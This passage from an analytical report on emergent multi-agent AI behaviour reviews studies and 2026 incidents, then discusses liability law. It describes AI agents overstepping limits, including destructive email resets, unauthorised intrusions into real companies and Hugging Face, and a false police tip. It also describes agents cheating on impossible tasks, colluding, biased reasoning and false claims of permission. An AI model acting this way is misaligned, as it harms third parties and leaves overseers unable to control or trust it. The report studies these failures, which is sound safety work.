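(1 − 3/4,122)¹⁸²⁶ ≈ 26%

Kade's record is therefore weak evidence that the mixed town made a difference. The fact that none of the ten agents in the Claude town committed a crime is somewhat stronger evidence.

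Neighbours may also have restrained the agents. Grok agents broke the rules in 4.6% of their actions when they lived together, but in only 0.4% in the mixed town. Akkil and colleagues suggest that the more law-abiding majority held them back. But the mixed town had only three Grok agents, and none of them had Anchor's role. To separate the effects of neighbours and roles, researchers would have to keep each agent's model and role the same and change only its neighbours. The controlled experiments on the spread of cheating did something close to this, and give much better evidence that agents influence one another.

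Useful behaviour also appeared in the mixed town. On day 12, Lovely published an article that statistically analysed 2,110 recorded actions and made four predictions, with probabilities, so that others could check them later. It built on four earlier articles from the town, including one by Kade. Akkil and colleagues did not rely on its numbers, but the article still shows that agents can extend one another's work without anyone assigning the project. Lovely also built a monument to agents that had died.

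### Agents with real email accounts

An agent with an email account can do real damage, unlike one confined to a simulated town. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave agents access to working software and let people try to make them misbehave. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source program that connects a language model to tools, messaging services and a lasting memory. Each had its own virtual machine (a simulated computer on a remote server), which ran around the clock. The agents could run almost any command and edit their own instructions. They had email accounts and talked to people and other agents on Discord, a group chat service. Four of the six agents used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5 and two used Claude Opus 4.6.

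Over two weeks in February 2026, twenty AI researchers tried to trick, overload and confuse these agents. Shapira and colleagues describe eleven cases of failure. In the first, a researcher named Natalie asked an agent called Ash, which belonged to somebody else, to keep a made-up password secret. It went wrong in several steps:

1. Ash agreed, but later revealed that the secret existed, though not what it was.
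2. Natalie asked Ash to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting emails.
3. When Natalie insisted, Ash looked for alternatives and found that it could reset its whole email set-up, which it called the "nuclear" option.
4. Natalie approved this. Ash asked for confirmation, and she approved it again.
5. Ash carried out the reset, reported success and lost access to its email.

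Ash disabled something that belonged to its owner at the request of a person with no authority over it, and did not properly check that the secret was gone. The missing tool made the problem worse, but the main omission was a rule about whose permission Ash needed before a destructive action. Somebody could have written that rule in advance and tested it with a single agent, so this case is not good evidence of emergence, even though it happened in a live setting with many participants.

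In other cases, unsafe practices spread from one agent to another, or agents passed on libellous claims within their own community. Contact between agents could also help. In one of the failed attacks that Shapira and colleagues list, agents coordinated with each other about a suspicious request to look through their configuration files.

Shapira and colleagues reason that a single counterexample is enough to disprove a claim that a system is secure. This is sound, and common practice in computer security. They were not trying to estimate how often agents fail, and the eleven failures in two weeks are not a failure rate, because the participants were looking for weaknesses and the researchers selected the cases.

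Their set-up also went against OpenClaw's security advice, which warns that its agents are not meant for several users and that untrusted people should not have direct access to channels such as Discord. Following this advice would have prevented some of the attacks. But owners do not always follow advice, and an agent that reads email will receive messages from strangers even if its chat channel is private.

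### When "bug" is the right word

Some problems in these long runs were ordinary. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept replying to messages it had already answered. They first asked the agent to devise its own way to track its replies, and later restricted it to unread emails. They compare this to debugging ordinary software, although they were correcting an English instruction rather than code.

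By the four questions, this was a bug or something very close to one. Everyone understood that the agent should answer each message once, and other agents did not contribute to its failure to do so. The researchers needed several days of live use to find an instruction that fixed the cause, but they could have written it at the start.

A bug can also set off behaviour that is harder to classify. In Emergence AI's mixed town, the agents proposed creating a new agent called Lux. The Town Hall's administrator, a separate AI system that carried out the agents' decisions, marked the proposal as implemented, but Lux never appeared. The surviving agents spent several days preparing for its arrival. They adopted a welcome protocol, and two of them published a letter to the newcomer. Akkil and colleagues count a claim about Lux as misinformation because no such agent existed, but an agent that relied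 on the Town Hall's record might have made the claim in good faith. The administrator had departed from its specification, and the other agents acted on its mistake.

In other cases, an agent exploits a defect in someone else's software. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) describes a man who asked his agent to move him up the waiting list at a gym. The agent discovered that the booking system let one customer cancel another's reservation, and it removed a stranger from the list. It used this bug much as the simulated agents in hide-and-seek used inaccuracies in their arena. Repairing the bug would protect the gym's customers, but it would not stop the agent from looking for a similar weakness on the next website. The owner could have ruled this out by telling the agent not to interfere with other people's bookings, but few people would think to say so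 when asking for a place in a gym class.

### How much did people steer?

An agent that runs all day may still depend on people to start most of its actions. OpenClaw wakes its agents every 30 minutes by default to look for work, and owners can schedule other tasks. Yet Shapira and colleagues found that their agents rarely used these features without explicit instructions. People initiated most of the agents' actions, and the agents often asked for detailed guidance even when their owners had told them to act independently. Scheduled tasks also failed frequently until the researchers upgraded the software partway through the study, but the agents did not become noticeably more independent afterwards.

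Moltbook is a social network similar to Reddit but meant only for AI agents. Shapira and colleagues report that it gained 2.6 million registered agents in its first weeks. That figure doesn't measure how many agents posted without being asked. People can tell an agent to join, choose its personality and suggest what it should post. Opinions of the site varied widely, and an article in *MIT Technology Review* called it "peak AI theater".

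Changes in what agents post over time are hard to interpret for the same reason. If the agents on such a site start writing more about an idea, they may be influencing one another. But their owners may also have read about the idea and changed the agents' instructions, or a developer may have updated the model that many of them use. The timing of posts could help researchers judge whether a person prompted them, since an agent that wakes on a schedule will tend to post at more regular intervals than one that waits for a person's instructions. Timing would not reveal what those instructions said.

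The same uncertainty affects single incidents. In February 2026, *Malicious AI* (Schneier, 2026) drew attention to the case of a volunteer who maintained a widely used Python software library. After he rejected code submitted by an AI agent, the agent published a personal attack on him. He said the agent had acted autonomously and was trying to shame him into accepting the code. One of Schneier's readers objected that nobody could know this without seeing the agent's prompt. The incident shows that an agent can carry out harassment, but finding out whether the agent came up with the idea would require its instructions, which only its unknown owner could provide.

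## What investigations of real incidents found

In a few incidents, investigators have had the instructions, the logs and sometimes the agents' written reasoning, all of which are missing in the case of the Python volunteer. These records let them begin to separate the faults that started an incident from the behaviour that followed. One early case did not involve language models.

### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

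That afternoon, the main US share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as quickly. More than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities took place at prices more than 60% away from their values moments earlier, some at a penny a share or less.

In September 2010, staff of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint account based on trading records. They described the first phase in these steps:

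1. At 2:32 p.m., a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 futures contracts that follow the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against falling prices. Its selling program aimed for 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, and took no account of price or time.
2. High-frequency traders, whose programs trade many times a second and rarely hold anything for long, bought many of the contracts and then began to sell them again.
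3. Few other buyers were left, so these traders passed contracts back and forth among themselves. In one period of 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their holdings.
4. All this trading raised the volume, and the selling program responded by selling faster.
5. An automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading for five seconds, after which prices steadied and began to recover.

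The programs' rules combined badly at the fourth step. If other traders exchange 10,000 contracts in a minute, a program with a 9% target sells about 900 in the next minute. If they trade the same contracts back and forth until the volume reaches 20,000, it sells about 1,800, although there are no more willing buyers than before. Nothing in the program malfunctioned; it used volume as a sign of demand, which is usually sensible.

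People still dispute whether the interacting programs caused the crash or only amplified it. In reply to the regulators, the exchange said that the fund company accounted for less than 9% of volume while it was selling, and made more than half its sales while prices were rising. Andrei Kirilenko, Albert Kyle and two other economists examined individual trade records and concluded that high-frequency traders did not trigger the crash but made the price swings worse. Albert Menkveld and Bart Yueshen blamed a breakdown in the trading that normally keeps prices in linked markets together.

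In 2015, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, a trader in London, with manipulating the market by placing large orders that he intended to cancel. They alleged that his orders had contributed to the crash, and he later pleaded guilty to fraud and to this kind of manipulation. But Eric Aldrich, Joseph Grundfest and Gregory Laughlin reconstructed the market's orders to the millisecond and found it highly unlikely that he had caused the crash. They judged the regulators' earlier explanation consistent with the data.

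According to the regulators, the same fund company had sold just as many contracts in a single day within the previous year, but over more than five hours and with methods that considered price and time. The size of the sale was therefore not enough to cause a crash by itself. The speed of the sale and the nervous market that day probably both mattered. Nobody can replay the afternoon without the selling program, or without the high-frequency traders, to find out how much each contributed.

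### Agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skills in which each agent was supposed to work alone. About 1,200 of them left messages for one another on an improvised board, and about 700 took part in an unauthorised intrusion into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

OpenAI later let three outside researchers study the agents' behaviour at its offices. Two work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and the third for Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), traces the start of the incident to an ordinary fault in the test: some tasks were unintentionally impossible. The agents that looked for a way to cheat, and so discovered the other agents, usually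 had one of these tasks.

Over 50 agents joined the board within a few hours. At first they mostly asked each other for help, but later they mainly shared ideas, mostly about cheating. Dozens or hundreds of agents with different tasks then worked together on methods that would help all of them. One agent became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. The agents that received its assignments often passed parts of them on, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work from it directly or indirectly. The agents also developed signals for claiming shared equipment or telling others to stop. These did not always work, and some projects broke down in conflict.

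Some agents risked failing their own task to obtain information for the group. The coordinator often told other agents to recruit volunteers who had little of their budget left, and these recruiters sometimes put considerable pressure on them. Several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs this way. This is stronger evidence of a collective goal, in the sense Hammond and colleagues borrowed from Dennett, than anything they could cite in early 2025, because a goal of helping the group would predict such sacrifices better than a goal of passing one's own task. However, some volunteers believed they had already lost any chance of passing, so they were not giving up much.

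The group also had abilities that its members lacked. Wijk and colleagues believe it reached several milestones that even a long-running agent of similar ability would probably not have reached alone. Anderson cautions that in an Anthropic test, groups found about as many security flaws as single agents that processed the same amount of text. Some of the group's advantage may therefore have come from doing more work. But Anderson expects coordination to help more in a real attack than in a search for flaws in separate pieces of code.

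### Why so many agents joined

At the height of the intrusion, 533 agents were active on the board, and more than 90% quickly joined in. According to Wijk and colleagues, the agents recognised that the activity was unethical and outside their assignment. They joined because they expected it to help the group's research into cheating and because they were generally inclined to help their peers. Some gave their peers' conduct as a reason to continue. At least one agent declined, but Anderson knew of no evidence that any agent tried to report or stop the others.

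The researchers' data covered only agents that took part in the board at some point, a small minority of those OpenAI had launched, so the figures do not show that contact with the group would lead nine out of ten agents to join an intrusion. As Anderson points out, an agent was unlikely to find the board unless it was already looking for a way to cheat, so the group may have given many of its members an excuse for something they were inclined to do anyway. In the laboratory experiments on the spread of cheating, the experimenters avoided this problem by choosing which agents saw a cheat.

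OpenAI also believes that training models to work as assistants under a coordinating agent played an important role in making these agents defer to others. If so, part of the group's behaviour came from a habit each agent already had. Tests with invented peers could reveal that habit, but not what hundreds of such agents would organise together.

Wijk and colleagues spent only six days on site, over three visits. OpenAI set the dates they could examine, and the scope excluded earlier incidents during training and OpenAI's own inquiry. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from their report, but they state that the report notes every removal important to their conclusions. They took no payment, but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. They also acknowledge that they made some decisions about wording and redaction partly to avoid discouraging other companies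 from inviting investigators.

The three researchers had about 1,300 full records of agents' actions and reasoning, far too much to read themselves, so they relied heavily on AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. The data was also missing a small part of the activity. Until their third visit, the researchers mistook the coordinating agent's name for the name of a phase in one of the group's projects. The counts of agents and messages are probably their firmest findings, and the explanations of motive are less certain because they depend on what agents wrote about themselves.

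### Anthropic's first explanation

OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July, and Anthropic then searched the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, described three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Each model was working alone on an exercise in which it had to find a hidden piece of data on a fictional network. Each was told that it had no internet access, but it did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the contractor that built the exercises.

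The three models responded differently. Opus 4.7 found a real company with the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four separate runs, even after recognising that the company was real. Mythos 5 published harmful software that 15 outside systems ran, while insisting in its written reasoning that the internet was simulated. An internal research model broke into a company's systems after its practice target had shut down, and stopped when it realised that the company was unrelated to the exercise.

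Anthropic judged these incidents "closer to a harness and operational failure" than to misalignment. A harness is the software that connects a model to its tools and tasks. Anthropic argued that the models had reason to think the real systems were part of the exercise, because it had told them they had no internet access. It was also encouraged that the newest of the three models had stopped on its own.

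A month later, Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) still described a failure of operational security, but also identified two problems with the models. One was motivated reasoning, which it now calls biased reasoning: the models interpreted evidence in ways that let them carry on. The other was recklessness, a willingness to do harm to finish a narrow task.

On 9 September, Anthropic published a much longer assessment and withdrew part of its first account. It said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote. It had also found a fourth incident, involving an early version of Opus 4.6. That model had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to give up eight times, but a configuration error prevented it from ending the task. The model then broke into an outside party's system. A search of about 481 million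 records found no other case as severe.

### Re-running the models with altered conditions

Unlike the flash crash, these incidents can be partly replayed. Researchers at Anthropic took the record of a run, cut it off at a chosen point, edited it and let the model continue from there many times. Another model simulated the outside systems when a continuation ran for several turns, and an AI grader checked whether the harmful action still occurred. If a false belief had caused the action, adding evidence against that belief should have made the action less common.

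| Model | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Added signs that the internet was real | It said that the target might be real in about 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acted just as often, in about 45% |
| Mythos 5 | Added a line stating outright that the system was on the public internet | It never continued with the original plan, but looked for a simulated way to carry it out in 22% of reruns |
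| Internal research model | Nothing, starting from the point where it had originally stopped | It stopped within ten actions in 5.5% of reruns |
| Internal research model | Started its reasoning with a statement that the target was real | It always stopped |
| Internal research model | Allowed it to end a broken task without penalty | It always gave up within four turns of finding its target gone |
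| Opus 4.7 | Added a record showing that the company was real | It acted against the company in about 67% of reruns, compared with 69% before |
| Opus 4.7 | Added a notice on the company's system forbidding access | It acted in about 23%, and nearly always only read information |

The first explanation fits Mythos 5 badly. Signs that the internet was real changed what the model said but not how often it acted, and only an unambiguous statement that it was real stopped it. Mythos 5 may therefore have needed to be nearly certain that it was doing real harm before it would stop, which is reckless whether or not its stated belief was sincere. Opus 4.7 already knew that the company was real, and its behaviour depended mainly on whether it thought it had permission. It usually told the researchers that it had permission, but conceded that it didn't whenever they asked who had granted it.

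The reruns also weakened the most reassuring part of the July account, which was that the internal model had stopped by itself in the original run. When rerun from the same point, it rarely stopped. If every stretch of ten actions had an independent 5.5% chance of ending the attack, the model would have a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions. Anthropic does not know whether the chances are independent, and if they are not, the model might have continued indefinitely.

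Anthropic also tested for bias directly by showing fresh copies of Mythos 5 the responses that the original model had received from outside systems, one at a time and without the rest of the record. The copies judged 79% of the responses to come from real systems, whereas the original had clearly said so about only 1% during the incident. Some of that difference may be reasonable, because the original had been told that there was no internet access and the copies had not. Anthropic's other results are harder to explain this way. For example, Mythos 5 admitted possible harm in 27% of answers when the question described the answer as private, and in 13% otherwise.

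In reruns, Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a reminder of which systems were in scope came immediately before its next action, but only 40% of the time when it had taken three more turns since the reminder. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which the model's own recent activity outweighs an earlier instruction. A short test that gives the rules at the start could easily miss this, since these runs lasted about 10 to 34 hours.

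The method has weaknesses. Every rerun started from a record that already contained many of the model's own actions, some of them harmful, and the edited evidence may have looked artificial. Anthropic also used AI graders and could not check all their judgements by hand. It is more confident in the differences between conditions than in any single percentage, which seems right.

To see how models behaved from the beginning, Anthropic built a simulated exercise that could be solved only by going outside the permitted systems. Mythos 5 did something severely harmful in 82% of runs. The newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in 31% and 33%, and Sonnet 5 in 12%. Another AI system was trying to provoke bad behaviour, so these figures are not estimates for ordinary use. The newer models did serious harm only when they had said that the environment was simulated, and in this exercise they were right.

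### Training a model on 80 flawed task environments

Anthropic suspected that some of this behaviour came from training. Its models learn partly by reinforcement learning, in which they attempt tasks and a scoring program rewards success. A task with no honest solution can therefore teach them reward hacking. In spring 2026, Anthropic stopped changing its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of them for problems, including broken tasks and reward hacking.

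To test the idea, Anthropic deliberately trained a large model on 80 real environments of this kind. Some had rewarded cheating in an earlier training run, and reviewers had found that the others could do so. In simulated versions of the summer's incidents, the trained model broke out of its simulated confinement, attacked simulated companies and tampered with its own reward. It also gave advice about biological weapons when a grader would reward this. Neither the same model before the extra training nor Anthropic's public models behaved this badly.

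The clearest comparison comes from a simplified simulation of the OpenAI case. According to Anthropic, the specially trained model attacked the simulated version of Hugging Face in 38% of runs, while eight ordinary Claude models never did. The model could see notes from other agents, but no other agents were running alongside it. Flawed training can therefore lead a model to take part in such an attack, even without the social pressure on the OpenAI agents.

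None of the training tasks required the model to attack anyone, so the behaviour spread well beyond what the model had practised. In tests without a clear grader, however, the model seemed well behaved, and a company that had run only those tests might have approved it.

The experiment shows that flawed environments can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused the real incidents. Anthropic picked 80 flawed environments for it, whereas an ordinary training run mixes a smaller share of flawed environments with good ones. All the attacks were also simulated. When Anthropic looked for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, it found milder examples in training, but these did not become more common as training went on, and it found no single cause. Anthropic does not think cheating in training is the only cause of its own incidents or of other companies'.

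Anthropic identifies one of its own decisions as a mistake. It had trained two versions of Mythos 5, one of them partly on tasks that rewarded the model for accepting that it could not succeed. Anthropic released the other version, which did slightly worse on alignment tests but which employees found much more usable. In a later experiment, a version trained more on such tasks showed much less biased reasoning. The decision was several steps removed from the harm, and it is the kind of human cause that Kim wants investigators to look for.

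### Incidents without a mistaken internet connection

Misconfigured exercises, in which the instructions did not match the facts, do not seem to fully explain the models' behaviour. The UK's AI Security Institute had already run a similar exercise in which it deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the intended scope in ways that affected real people and organisations.

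Anderson writes that copies of Mythos 5 in separate runs coordinated through public websites and used accounts that other copies had created. In Anthropic's own four incidents, by contrast, every model acted alone. A single agent can therefore cause this kind of harm, but agents in an open environment may also find each other without anyone connecting them.

All these agents had instructions to hack something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, describes more varied cases. Claude exploited a basic flaw in outside software to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got round restrictions on access to data, and evaded limits on its own web-browsing tool. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state or local government agencies in the US. Anthropic found minimal real-world effects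 and considered these cases much less severe than the earlier ones.

In one case, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a local police department a tip about a homicide, claiming to have seen someone "matching the description in the area" (IANS, *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites*, 2026). The website worked properly, since a police form should accept tips from strangers. The tip was a false statement to the police, though it would have been a harmless test result if the website had been an imitation.

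In September, Anthropic had written that the behaviour behind its more serious incidents was unlikely to arise in ordinary use, where nobody tells the model to carry out an attack. The October cases were less severe, so they do not refute this, but they show that Claude sometimes worked around obstacles during the company's internal use as well as in evaluations. Nobody can calculate a rate from these cases without knowing how many tasks Anthropic searched to find them. Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company responded by cutting off live web access for its internal evaluations.

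### Applying the four questions

For agents that use the internet, the table lists a simulated internet separately from running alone, because a simulation can reveal the behaviour without causing the harm.

| Case | A part departed from its specification? | Appears when parts run alone? | Effect of repairing the defect | Specification possible beforehand? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flash crash | Not on the regulators' account, though one trader broke the law | No | No faulty program to repair | Yes, by exchanges and regulators |
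| OpenAI and Hugging Face | Yes: the tasks, the isolation and the agents | Attempts to cheat do, but not the joint project | Working tasks would remove the usual trigger; the effect on the tendency is untested | Yes |
| Anthropic's four incidents | Yes, the test environment and the models | No, but a simulated internet is enough | Would have prevented these incidents, but not the tendency | Yes, a list of permitted systems |
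| UK AI Security Institute test | Yes, the model | No, but a simulated internet is enough | No mistaken connection to repair | Yes |
| Claude on real websites | Yes, the model, and in some cases outside software | No, but imitation websites could show it | Cutting off the web protects only the tests | Yes, for each known kind of action |

Of these incidents, the flash crash comes closest to a case where each part worked correctly but together they caused harm. No trader could have specified how everyone else's programs should behave, but exchanges and regulators could set rules for the whole market. After the crash, they introduced trading pauses for individual shares and banned the placeholder prices that had allowed trades at a penny. These rules limit the damage from many kinds of interaction, including ones nobody has thought of.

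The OpenAI case involved several bugs and a group behaviour that no one agent could have produced. Anderson reports that OpenAI at one stage cleared the original message board without noticing what it was, and the agents eventually rebuilt it. Clearing the board left their reasons for working together in place. Repairing the impossible tasks would have done more to address the cause, since those tasks gave most of the agents a reason to look for help.

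Anthropic's four incidents look less emergent. Each involved one model, and a tester with a good enough simulation could have found the behaviour beforehand. Anthropic had never tested a model on a hacking exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signals about whether the internet was real. Such a test is much easier to think of now than it was in the spring.

### The case for operational error

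Many security engineers would describe most of these incidents as failures to run a dangerous test safely. In *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* (Booth, 2026), Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, a former auditor of high-risk systems such as those in nuclear plants, argues that OpenAI's test environment was never truly sealed off. Nuclear plants often physically disconnect their high-risk systems. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* likewise attributes Anthropic's incidents to the misconfiguration rather than to a model deciding to break out.

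A lot of evidence supports this view. OpenAI gave agents tasks they could not complete and intentionally switched off some of its monitoring for the tests. Without checking, Anthropic told models they had no internet access. It also didn't tell them which systems were in scope, and in one case it gave a model no working way to stop. Anthropic still believes none of its four incidents would have happened if the contractor's environments had been isolated as intended.

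Operational errors are only part of the explanation. The UK institute had deliberately connected its test to the internet, and Mythos 5 still went beyond the intended scope in about a fifth of the runs. In Anthropic's simulations, the share of runs with severe harm ranged from 12% to 82% across models under the same conditions, so something about the models must matter. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had broken out of test environments before and that the company could not patch everything a creative AI might do. Operators will make mistakes again, and how much harm follows will depend partly on how the agents act when they do.

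The two explanations also lead to some of the same precautions. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to confirm that every exercise is solvable before running it. An impossible task is an operational error, but it is dangerous because of how these agents tend to behave when they get stuck. Anthropic also asks partners to state limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may turn out to be false.

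## How the law treats harm that nobody specified

Unlike investigators, courts and regulators have to decide who should pay for an incident, even when nobody intended the harm and no engineer can point to a defective part. The areas of law that matter most are negligence, product liability, safety regulation and competition law. Only some of their tests depend on whether anyone could have predicted the behaviour.

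### Negligence and foreseeable harm

Someone who sues for negligence generally has to show that the defendant owed them a duty of care, failed to take reasonable care, and so caused harm of a foreseeable kind. The defendant need not have foreseen the exact course of events. In the British case *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), post office workers left an open manhole unattended, with a tent over it and paraffin lamps around it. Two boys went in to explore, a lamp fell into the hole, and the vapour exploded, severely burning one of them. The House of Lords held the workers' employer liable because it was foreseeable that a paraffin lamp might burn a child, even though the explosion was not.

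The Court of Appeal reached the opposite result soon afterwards in *Doughty v Turner Manufacturing*. An asbestos cement cover slipped into a vat of extremely hot liquid, which erupted a minute or two later and burned a worker. The employer could have foreseen a splash, but nobody knew at the time that heat would change the cover chemically and cause an eruption. The court treated the eruption as a different kind of accident from a splash. If the judges had described the harm as "burns from hot liquid", the worker would probably have won.

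Much therefore depends on how broadly a court describes the harm. If an agent deletes a customer's files while trying to free up storage, the customer's lawyers will call the harm a loss of data, which is a familiar risk, while the company's lawyers will describe the peculiar chain of events that led to it.

Courts usually decide who is at fault by asking what a defendant intended or could have foreseen. The legal scholar Ryan Calo argued in *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (2015) that emergent behaviour would strain this test. People value some systems for finding solutions that their designers did not think of, but such systems may also cause harm that the designers did not anticipate. People could then be harmed without anyone being legally at fault.

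Calo gave a sharper example in a 2018 article, *Is the Law Ready for Driverless Cars?* A manufacturer gives a hybrid car the goal of saving fuel and some freedom to experiment. The car learns that it runs more efficiently when it starts the day with a full battery, so it runs its petrol engine overnight in the garage, and the fumes kill the household. The manufacturer had prepared for crashes, but poisoning is a different kind of harm, not just an unusual way for a crash to happen.

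One answer is that the manufacturer could have foreseen the harm. Engineers have long known that exhaust fumes kill people in closed garages, and this company let a car start its own engine. Knowing that a system will do surprising things is also a reason to limit what it can do. But a vague expectation that something might go wrong is not usually enough for liability, so this answer works only when someone could have predicted the kind of harm.

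Jack Balkin replied to Calo in *The Path of Robotics Law* (2015). He agreed that emergent behaviour makes it harder to decide who is responsible, but he doubted that lawyers should start from a technology's essential features, because its effects depend on how people build and use it. On this view, the law's task is to divide responsibility among those people.

What counts as foreseeable also changes as evidence accumulates. After the incidents of 2026, a company that runs hacking tests could hardly claim that nobody expects agents to leave the test environment. The problem Calo describes is therefore worst for the first victims of a new kind of harm.

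### The responsibility gap

The philosopher Andreas Matthias made a more general argument in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004), which covers moral responsibility as well as legal liability. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it.
2. A machine that keeps learning changes the rules it acts on, so its manufacturer and operator cannot fully predict or control it.
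3. Nobody can therefore justly be held responsible for some of what it does.

Matthias concluded that society must either stop using such machines or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

The third step is the weak one, because people who cannot predict a machine's next action may still decide whether to release it, what it can access, who watches it and when to switch it off. Deborah Johnson argued in *Technology with No Human Responsibility?* (2015) that a responsibility gap is not inevitable, because people choose the practices that make someone answerable for a technology. They could also refuse machines for which nobody will answer.

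The law often requires people to pay for harm that they did not personally cause or foresee. An employer can be liable for an employee's negligence even if it chose and supervised that employee carefully. The comparison with AI is imperfect, because the employee must normally have committed a legal wrong, and a program is not a legal person that can commit one. Still, the rule shows that someone can fairly owe compensation without being to blame. Matthias's argument is more convincing about blame than about compensation.

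Groups of agents with different owners are a harder case, because each owner controls only part of the group. Reid and colleagues try to identify who can act on each risk they discuss. They also look for risks that no existing organisation can deal with, and the replies to Matthias are weakest for those risks.

### When a product is defective without a bug

Product liability does not require carelessness. The injured person has to prove that a product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused the damage. In the EU, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The text originally said "after 9 December", which left a one-day gap between the old rules and the new. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU)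 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December".

Software now explicitly counts as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or in the cloud, and an AI developer counts as a manufacturer. The Directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for defects in that software.

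A product is defective under the Directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires, so it can be defective without containing a bug. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including two listed factors that closely fit emergent behaviour: the effect of any ability to keep learning after sale, and the foreseeable effect of other products that people can be expected to use with it. According to the preamble, a company that builds a product capable of acting in ways nobody expected should still have to answer for any harm that results.

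For physical injuries, this removes much of the difficulty Calo raises. The public is surely entitled to expect that a parked car will not fill a house with fumes, whether or not its manufacturer thought of it.

Under the Directive, manufacturers also can't argue that a defect arose only after the sale if it was caused by software, updates or missing safety updates within their control. They keep control for as long as they can supply updates. If an AI system's continued learning changes it substantially, the law treats it as a new product from that moment, and the usual ten-year limit on claims restarts.

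Proving a defect in a learning system can be very hard, particularly if nobody can replay what happened. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, courts must therefore presume the defect, the causal link or both, as long as the claimant shows that whatever is presumed is likely. The claimant does not have to explain how the AI works to show this difficulty. The manufacturer can still produce evidence against the presumption.

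Under these rules, individuals can claim only for death, injury, damage to property that is not used purely for work, and the loss of data they do not use for work. If an agent wiped someone's private email, that person could therefore claim, unless a free backup existed. Privacy breaches, discrimination and purely financial losses are not grounds for a claim by themselves. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) points out that a company selling an agent under its own brand will be liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses.

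The Directive would also have done little for the victims of the 2026 incidents, because they were organisations. It also exempts a manufacturer that never placed the product on the market or put it into service, and some of the agents involved were still in testing. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) reports that the incidents intensified a debate about liability for harm during testing. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament called for new liability rules in October, and that the centre-right replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act.

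### Defects that nobody could have discovered

A manufacturer also escapes liability if it proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. A company could try to use this defence for emergent behaviour, but the Directive limits it. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, even if the company did not have it. The relevant period includes the whole time the product was under the manufacturer's control, so a company that can still update its software has to keep up with new research. Countries may also keep existing laws that exclude the defence, or exclude it for particular kinds of products.

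Much will depend on how courts define the defect. Suppose an agent learns a dangerous habit from its customers. If courts treat the habit itself as the defect, the manufacturer may be able to show that nobody could have found it before release. If they instead treat the defect as the agent's ability to acquire dangerous habits without adequate limits, published research has already described that problem. The second reading seems closer to the Directive's preamble, but no court has yet ruled on this.

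Weak emergence does not automatically satisfy the defence either. Running the system may still reveal the behaviour, so a manufacturer would have to explain why no available test could have revealed it. The manufacturer can argue this more easily if the harm depended on another company's agent that did not yet exist.

The new rules will not be the same in every member state when they take effect. In late summer, Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reported that three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished changing their laws and twelve had draft laws. Finland was still excluding the defence for undiscoverable defects, Hungary was restricting it for medicines, and Germany was keeping it except for genetic engineering products. Germany's parliament passed its law in October, according to the governing coalition's press release *Umfassende Modernisierung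 des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). Austria's government had still not sent parliament a bill as of 4 December, according to Januschewsky's *Neue Produkthaftung* (2026).

If a country misses the deadline for writing the Directive into national law, claimants there generally can't rely on the Directive itself against a private company. Courts would have to apply the old law, interpreting it in line with the Directive as far as the old law's wording allows.

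### Monitoring under the EU AI Act

Liability rules mostly apply after someone has suffered harm, whereas safety regulation is meant to prevent it. The EU AI Act defines an AI system as one that operates with some autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". The word "may" makes adaptation optional, so the Act still covers a model that never changes after release, although the Institute for the Future of Work's *Inside the Black Box* (2025) presents adaptation as a requirement.

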